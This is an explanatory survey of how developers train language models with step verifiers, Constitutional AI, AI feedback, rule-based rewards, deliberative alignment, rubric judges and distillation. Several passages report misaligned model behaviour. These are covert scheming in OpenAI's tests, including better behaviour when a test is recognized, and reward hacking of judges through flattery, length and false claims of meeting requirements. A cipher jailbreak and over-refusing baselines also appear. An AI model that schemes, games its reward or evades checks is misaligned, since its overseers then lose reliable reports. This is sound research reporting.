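Meta also had people judge individual steps in tool use, where one task can involve several searches or program runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared two candidate messages at each point in a dialogue, or edited one if both had major problems. The better message then became part of the dialogue, and annotators moved on to the next. Steps are easy to define in this setting because each message is one step.

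### Verifiers that write out their reasons

Later work has often replaced the single score with a written assessment. A generative PRM is a language model that reasons about each step before judging it. *STRIDE* (2026) trains such a verifier to write a short analysis of every step, which gives the model solving the problem much more information than one signal about the final answer.

These verifiers also make mistakes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes accepting a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one, and detecting an error but identifying the wrong step. Whether a step counts as incorrect also depends on how errors are defined. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself follows logically.

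DeepSeek returned to checking reasoning in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025). R1's rule-based reward doesn't work for proofs, because they have no final answer to match. DeepSeek trained a verifier that lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could give the right score while inventing flaws, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training the model that writes proofs, and kept improving the verifier as the proofs became harder to check.

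This partly reverses the decision on R1. The verifier scores the whole proof, so DeepSeek didn't have to define a step. But it did use a learned judge of reasoning as a reward, and it took on the work of retraining that judge. The effort was presumably worth it for proofs because no easier reward was available.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) checks proofs step by step under very strict rules. Its prompts tell a model to split a proof into single deductions and treat each one as open by default. The model can mark a deduction as verified only if everything it relies on has an exact statement and either a proof or a precise source. It may not replace a bad deduction with a different argument. This procedure checks finished proofs and would be very slow as a reward for millions of samples.

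### New labels and credit for long tasks

Researchers are still looking for cheaper and better step labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to help generate flawed solutions in which the position of the first error is known in advance. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from how confidently a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to its experts at each step. The resulting PRM finds the lowest-scoring step in a solution, and the model then rewrites from there. These labels take no human work, but they measure a model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

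Other work brings step-level signals back into GRPO. *VeriGate* (2026) warns, as DeepSeek did, that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit their flaws, and proposes using a verifier to control when step-level feedback applies. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) is part of a line of work that samples new continuations from selected points in an answer during training. *Math-Shepherd* used the same idea to produce its labels, but here the results of the continuations can be used directly to compute the advantage, without a learned PRM that the policy could exploit. This requires more sampling, which already takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

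Process supervision has produced modest gains so far. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that its version raised the average score on four tests from 41.0 to 43.6 for one model and from 51.2 to 52.3 for another, while shortening answers by 11% to 14%. S-GRPO, a competing method that also uses process supervision, scored below plain GRPO on both models. A large developer would have little reason to complicate a working training process for differences this small.

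The case for step-level credit is stronger for agents. If an agent makes a hundred tool calls and fails, a single reward of 0 gives almost no information about which call caused the failure, and each new attempt takes a long time. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert lists credit assignment over long tasks among the unsolved problems, even though reinforcement learning has become much more stable.

*DeepTool* (2026) gives a reward for each tool call within GRPO:

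reward = (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0) × similarity between the call and a reference call

The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before the tool call, so the model can think in any way that leads to the right action. This avoids two of DeepSeek's objections, because a tool call is a clearly defined step and a program can compare it with the reference. But every step needs a reference call, and an agent that found a different but equally good route would lose reward.

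Developers can also get dense feedback without judging steps. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one way, on-policy distillation, in which teacher models provide a signal at every token.

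## Constitutional AI and other feedback from written principles

Developers first relied on paid human raters to judge which of two replies to a dangerous request is less harmful, a question that a verifier for arithmetic or proofs can't settle. In December 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model makes these judgments by following a short list of written principles. Lambert treats it as one kind of AI feedback, the broader practice of using models to judge or produce training data.

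Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) hoped in *Constitutional AI* that written principles would replace human labels, make models less harmful, and make the aims of training easier to inspect. The evidence from large models is much better for the first two benefits than for the third.

### Critique and revision

The first phase started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, they asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that such hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

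Bai and colleagues trained the model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the first answers and the critiques. The method resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since the model learns from improved versions of its own answers. But rewriting, unlike selection alone, can produce an answer that the model would almost never give on its first attempt.

Each principle in this phase consists of two instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. With 182,831 prompts, this produced about 730,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and, to preserve helpfulness, on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

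The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often wrong or overstated, even those from the largest, 52-billion-parameter model. In a shoplifting example, the model objected in its fourth critique that the answer might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned any. Small models' revisions were less harmful when the critique step was included, but it made little difference for large models. Anthropic kept the step partly for transparency, but if a revision doesn't depend on the critique, the critique doesn't reliably explain why the answer improved.

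### Preferences chosen by a principle

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and both answers. One of the 16 principles for this phase is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

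Suppose that for the wifi prompt, answer A explains the objection and answer B insults the user. If the feedback model gives the letter A a probability of 80% and B 20%, those probabilities become the label. Under InstructGPT's formula, a reward model predicts 80% when it scores A 1.39 points above B, so this label trains it toward that gap. With a label of 100%, training keeps pushing the scores apart, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones.

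The team also let the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. This made it more accurate, but it then gave one option a probability near 100%. They therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the preferred option's target lead at 0.41 points. Without this limit, the final model gave more extreme answers.

The rest of the method is ordinary RLHF. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still labeled about 43% of the comparisons.

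### Harmlessness against helpfulness

Crowdworkers chose between two models' answers in conversation, and Anthropic converted their choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were almost never evasive, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals. The version whose feedback model reasoned in writing was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose feedback model did not.

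This comparison favors the constitutional models. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. It had collected the human training labels earlier, without that instruction, and they probably rewarded evasiveness. Some of the constitutional models' advantage may therefore come from a better definition of a good answer, which human raters could also have applied. But changing a principle is far quicker than collecting the labels again, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for developing the method.

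Models trained with too much reinforcement learning reacted too harshly to harmful prompts or added the same reassurance to most of their answers, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading outputs.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with either human preference labels or labels from the large PaLM 2, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Language models tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt, so the team had the large model judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged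 the results. The table shows how often human evaluators preferred the first model in each pair.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a labeler of the policy's size against SFT only | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct AI scores against SFT only | 74% | 66% |

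The method in the last row uses no reward model. Instead, the small PaLM 2 scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For dialogue, the policy started from the same checkpoint as the scoring model, so the gain there didn't come from a stronger model.

On harmful prompts, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset, so weaknesses in that dataset may explain part of the 12-point lead. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, which can sway evaluators, but they still beat SFT after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

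The study is good evidence that AI labels can match human ones on these tasks, but it leaves open whether preference training is the best use of a strong model. Many open models of 2023 first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then learned from GPT-4's preference labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that the second stage mostly made up for the weak GPT-3.5 answers used in the first.

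In one study, researchers fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts, then used the other 90% for DPO on GPT-4's preferences. The combination beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, in some cases by more than 10 points on AlpacaEval. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, DPO added little or nothing. The test should have favored AI feedback, because GPT-4 also judged the final models, using the same instructions as for the training labels.

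Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem of 100 possible answers. The student's answers rank around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback on the student's samples can reinforce only what the student already produces, so copying the teacher earns more reward. Results also varied with the base model. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences between its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences between Llama 7B's answers, while Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set of preferences.

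This result matters most to a developer who can copy a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model can't do. Anthropic's experiment didn't rely on a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues tested only how well models follow instructions, not harmlessness. They warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare good answers than to write them.

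### A replication with 8 billion parameters

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both phases on Llama 3 8B, using DPO for the second phase and GPT-4o as the judge. Training used 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 preference pairs. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn of the conversation.

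The final model also tended to get stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions and concluded that small models may not produce good enough output to improve themselves.

Zhang didn't train a larger model on the same data, so the experiment doesn't establish that size was the cause. DPO may have contributed, since Meta had seen similar repetition when it used DPO for Llama 3. The model may have lost helpfulness because Zhang's revisions and preference pairs came only from harmful prompts, whereas Anthropic mixed helpfulness data into both phases. The replication does show that a few thousand examples can make a small model much less compliant with harmful requests, and that someone has to check the revisions before training on them.

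### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI wanted its models to follow a much more exact policy on which requests to refuse and in what tone. In 2024 it described rule-based rewards, which split the policy into statements that a model can judge one at a time, for example that a response contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user, or that it complies with the request.

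Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model estimate the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer. The reward is then:

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ w · φ

A reward model trained only on helpfulness supplies the first term. To set the weights w, the team generated answers of known quality for each prompt, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The loss for each pair is:

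max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.5 points to instructions for a burglary and 0.2 to a polite refusal. The refusal's total must be at least 1 point higher, so the rules must add at least 2.3 more points to it than to the instructions. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in minutes.

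The rewards go directly into reinforcement learning with PPO, whereas Constitutional AI first trains a reward model on the judgments, which can lose detail. OpenAI had this problem with its human-labeled baseline, whose first version refused every safe prompt in the evaluation because the comparison data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The team had to fix the data.

Researchers at OpenAI then compared models about the size of GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

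| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Training with the rules led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than training on human labels, but the answers were somewhat less safe. Some developers might judge that trade less favorably than the F1 score suggests, since the model with no safety training scores higher on F1 than the one trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no forbidden content in 69.3% of answers from the model without safety training, 99.8% from the one trained on human labels and 96.0% from the one trained with rules. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the human labels.

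Rule-based rewards needed far less human labeling. The researchers labeled 518 answers and used them to refine the judge's instructions. A model trained on the same number of human-labeled safety examples did slightly worse than both main versions on safety and on needless refusals.

The largest model judged 93.6% of the labeled statements correctly, while the smallest, trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, judged 43.8% correctly. A group that had only small models could easily have concluded that the idea doesn't work.

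According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. This is the clearest case of written rules replacing human safety labels in production, though they replaced only some of the labels. According to its GPT-4 documentation, OpenAI also collected rankings from labelers who tried to get around the model's safeguards, which made the model more robust but didn't fully solve the problem.

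### Teaching the model the policy itself

With rule-based rewards, as with Constitutional AI in its 2022 form, the model in training never sees the principles behind its rewards or revised examples. It has to infer them. For its o-series reasoning models OpenAI used a different approach, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
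2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and have the model reason about it and answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

The policy has been deleted from the prompt, like the hints in STaR, so the model has to learn to recall it. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the trick, recalls the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses.

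The method needs no human-written answers. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also a far stronger reasoner, so some or all of the improvement may have come from its reasoning rather than the policy.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a later experiment that better isolates the effect of the training. Versions of o3 and o4-mini were trained by the same method on principles against scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden aims. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is the strongest evidence here that teaching a frontier model a written policy can change its behavior. However, rare but serious failures remained, and the true effect may be smaller because a model may behave better when it recognizes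 a test.

Training a model on a policy also doesn't erase what it learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 study, attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model, and uses this attribution to make their answers safer at inference time.

### Claude's constitutions

Anthropic has trained Claude with Constitutional AI or methods derived from it since 2023, and published its first constitution for Claude in May of that year. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced that constitution partly because Claude had trouble applying its guidelines to new situations. DeepSeek also used a constitutional approach for V3.

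The replacement came to light before Anthropic announced it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell soon confirmed that the document was part of the model's training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The company published the full constitution in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Several Claude models contributed to it.

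Claude's new constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though a few absolute bans remain, such as on help with biological weapons.

Anthropic has also changed how it uses the constitution in training. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, explains that Claude uses the document to create training data, including material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings continue the second phase of the 2022 method. The material for learning the constitution is closer to deliberative alignment, because the model now learns the principles themselves. That may be why Opus 4.5 could recite them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods have therefore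 become more alike since OpenAI contrasted them in 2024.

This account establishes that Anthropic uses AI rankings for its production models, but not how many human labels those rankings replaced or how much safer they made Claude. Measuring the effect on safety would require a comparison with a version of Claude trained without the constitution.

Publishing the constitution makes Anthropic's aims much easier to inspect than a private collection of human preferences would. The current version, on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page, is the "final authority" on what the company wants Claude to be. But Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not match the document, and promises to report differences in places such as its system cards. The constitution covers only the general-access models, and some specialized ones don't fully fit it. A developer can also train a model on such a document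 and release the model before the public has seen the text, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5.

A list of principles, even if complete and current, doesn't show which ones affect the model. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of revised answers. Researchers used *C3AI* (2025), a framework for designing constitutions and testing whether models follow them, to build an effective constitution from 15 of 58 candidate principles. Finding out whether a model follows a given principle requires testing its behavior.

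Outsiders have had less material to work with for deliberative alignment. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier work on the method supplied no concrete policies or datasets, so its team wrote policies for eight categories of risk, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The written reasoning of a model trained with this method can show which rule it applied to a request, but only if the reader has access to that reasoning and it reflects how the model reached its answer.

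## Rubrics and AI judges as rewards in general-purpose training

A constitution sets out values for every conversation, but it doesn't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. Such questions often have no single right answer for a program to check a response against, and neither do requests for a cover letter or for a research report that an agent compiles from dozens of web pages. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, so when training R1, DeepSeek used human annotators to create fine-tuning data for those tasks and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

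Several developers have since started using rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a judge model uses to score answers to one task or type of task. OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied a similar idea to refusals. The newer rubrics cover quality in general, and many apply to a single prompt.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted sum:

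reward = Σ (w · c) / Σ w

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

One of their prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. The table applies the study's rubric, slightly shortened, to two made-up answers. Answer A does the calculation carefully and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

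| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
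| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.49** |

The weights add up to 5.3, of which A earns 2.0 and B earns 2.6. But the fourth criterion has two parts. If the judge gives A full credit for its correct arithmetic despite the missing lower dose, A earns 2.7 and its reward rises to 0.51. A then scores higher than B, so one small grading error would lead GRPO to train the model toward the riskier answer.

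### What rubrics added in the Scale AI experiments

Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics from reference answers, using GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The model did better than with the weighted sum when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave such a score without a rubric, this version brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA result is more convincing because HealthBench grades by rubric, which suits a model trained on rubrics, and uses the same judge as the training did, GPT-4o-mini.

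In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

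Most of the gain over the plain judge came from giving the judge any specific information about what a good answer contains. A reference answer did almost as well as a rubric written without one, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. An apparently identical setup scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another of theirs, so a gap of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, as is the apparent lead over physicians' rubrics.

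The number of criteria seems to matter more than their weights. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Policies trained with judges of various sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. Rubrics helped most with the weakest judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

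### A judge that writes its own principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that doesn't need a rubric prepared for every prompt. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles suited to that case, critiques each answer against them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

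Principles that a model writes for itself don't necessarily improve its judgments. When GPT-4o judged by principles it had written, its accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons went from 76.1% to 75.9%. It reached 77.8% when it used only the principles that had led to correct judgments. This indicates what good principles could achieve, but a judge working unaided couldn't select them this way, because the researchers needed the correct judgments to do so.

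They therefore trained the judge, a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, to write better ones. They first used rejection sampling to fine-tune it on its own correct judgments, leaving out cases it always got right. For some cases the prompt revealed the best answer, like the hints in STaR, but the judge then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. They next trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it gave the known best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise, so its reward was verifiable even though it was meant to judge tasks without a checkable answer.

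At test time the judge can assess the same answers many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. Two answers that both get a 7 in one judgment may have clearly different totals after 32. A second model, which only predicts whether a judgment is correct, can filter out the less reliable half of the judgments. The table gives accuracy in percent at picking the best answer. The scalar reward model, which outputs a number without a written assessment, uses the same base model as the judge and compatible training data.

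| Judge | Reward Bench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 judgments, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

Writing principles raised the average score for a single judgment from 67.5 to 69.9. But on both PPE tests, the plain scalar model still beat the generative one, even when the generative model had 32 attempts and a filter. Liu and colleagues call the scalar models biased toward particular kinds of task, and the scalar model's score of 57.9 on RMB supports that view. A developer who cared mostly about predicting human preferences might still have picked the scalar model in 2025.

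The study also measured only how well the judge ranks existing answers, and left using the judge as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

### DeepSeek's path to a model that judges itself

Before this study, DeepSeek had already used V3 to judge its own answers to open-ended questions, taking the model's votes as feedback and crediting Constitutional AI for the approach. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 averages 87.0% on RewardBench with one judgment. With six votes it averages 89.6%, slightly above the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested, which judged once. The report calls the effect on V3's own answers notable but doesn't measure it separately.

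R1, released a month later, still used scalar reward models, but V3 supplied the preference labels for helpfulness. V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. This left 66,000 pairs, which DeepSeek balanced for length. For V3.2, DeepSeek gave its generative reward model separate rubrics for each prompt.

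For V4, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The network that writes the answers also judges them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V4* that the model's reasoning ability carries over to its judgments, which makes the scores robust, and that "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" is enough. This is plausible, since checking an essay against criteria takes much of the same understanding as writing one, but DeepSeek reports no ablation of it.

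### Kimi K2 and MiMo-V2-Flash

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025, the same month *Rubrics as Rewards* came out, so Moonshot probably arrived at rubrics independently. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics describe the assistant Moonshot wants, for example one that is clear and doesn't flatter. Prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks. Moonshot's data team writes the third set for specific instructions. K2 can choose how to weigh most of the criteria instead of using a fixed weighted sum.

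Moonshot trained K2 to judge answers using preference data during SFT. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with K2's answers to problems that have verifiable rewards, hoping that better judgment on those problems would carry over to creative writing and advice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. That supports combining the two kinds of reward, but it isn't evidence that a judge's improvement on verifiable problems carries over to open-ended ones.

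Moonshot also used rubrics to filter its SFT data. Each synthetic tool-use task came with a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that a judge passed, which is a form of rejection sampling.

Xiaomi's approach for MiMo-V2-Flash is closer to that of Gunjal and colleagues. An advanced judge model scores helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers, while programs and a judge together check mathematics, code and logic. For web pages the model builds, a visual judge scores appearance and function from a video of the page in use. Xiaomi found that video misled the judge less than screenshots did.

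### Learning to please the judge

AI judges have biases that a policy can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases toward long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. These biases now directly affect the reward, so reinforcement learning will teach the policy to exploit them if that is easier than doing the task.

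*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked this during training. Every 20 steps, the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same set of answers to prompts unlike those in training. The training judge's score kept rising, but the stronger judge's score rose, peaked, and then fell, while the training judge gave undeserved credit for more and more criteria. Constant overgenerosity by the training judge would not explain this pattern, because the two scores would then rise and fall together.

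A better judge solves only part of the problem, because the rubric itself can be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared the answers without one. The judges applied the rubric correctly, but the model had become worse at things the rubric left out, such as precision, relevance and brevity. The bicarbonate rubric has the same gap: an answer could meet all seven criteria and add a page of irrelevant or false statements without losing points.

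Both studies used a model as the independent standard, so the exact point at which quality starts to fall is uncertain. But DeepSeek had seen similar exploitation of learned rewards while training R1.

Moonshot's prescriptive rubrics address two of the habits above. They forbid K2 from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why its answer is good. For instruction following, a separate check looks for answers that falsely claim to have met a requirement. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the prescriptive rubrics also discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and the core rubrics favor a single clear answer.

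Moonshot and DeepSeek update the judge along with the policy, which at least keeps the policy from optimizing against a fixed target. For V3, DeepSeek had also trained its reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each reward, to reduce reward hacking in some tasks. It is less clear whether self-judging makes hacking less likely. A policy and judge that share one network may have the same weaknesses, and joint training could increase the model's bias toward its own style. Moonshot's verifiable problems and DeepSeek's human annotations presumably limit these effects, but neither company reports by how much.

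Researchers have proposed defenses that require fewer resources. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every step, so the policy can't learn a template that satisfies a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubrics before training begins. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains agents to search the web and write long reports with citations, using rubrics that evolve during training. None of these methods appear in the frontier reports discussed here.

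### The missing comparison with human-trained reward models

None of the work on rubrics described here reports a direct test of whether rubrics can replace human preference labels. A developer could run one by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with a reward model fitted to human preferences and one with a rubric judge, and having people compare the results blind. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other uses of an AI judge and with SFT. Liu and colleagues included scalar reward models, but tested only those models' judgments. The closest evidence is Google's PaLM 2 experiment, in which AI labels roughly matched human ones, but the AI labels weren't based on rubrics for individual prompts.

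The finished models don't show how much rubric rewards helped either. By July 17, 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on blind user votes, with more than 3,000 votes. But K2 also had a new base model, new SFT data and a great deal of training on verifiable tasks, and Moonshot published no version without the rubric reward.

Human labor has also shifted to other tasks, such as writing rubrics for Moonshot. Moonshot also needed a source of preference data to first teach K2 to judge. DeepSeek doesn't say how many "minimal" annotations V4 used or what the annotators did, so we can't work out how much human labeling the new judge saved.

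## On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives a training signal at every token, computed from the probabilities of a second model, the teacher. A rubric judge, by contrast, gives one score to a whole answer, even if it is thousands of tokens long. Two research groups published the method in 2023 as a way to train small models from larger ones. Developers of very large models now also use it to merge several specialist models into one general model.

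### A signal for every token

The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then processes the finished text once and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each position:

Σ over tokens v of student(v) · log(student(v) / teacher(v))

Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, can come next. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) + 0, or 0.32. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

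Many developers skip the sum and use only the token the student actually wrote. Its advantage, which takes the place of GRPO's, is:

advantage = log teacher(token) − log student(token)

If the student wrote B, the advantage is log 0.1 − log 0.4 = −1.39, and training makes B less likely. The advantage is +0.47 if it wrote A and zero if it wrote C. The average over the student's choices is −0.32, which is the negative of the divergence.

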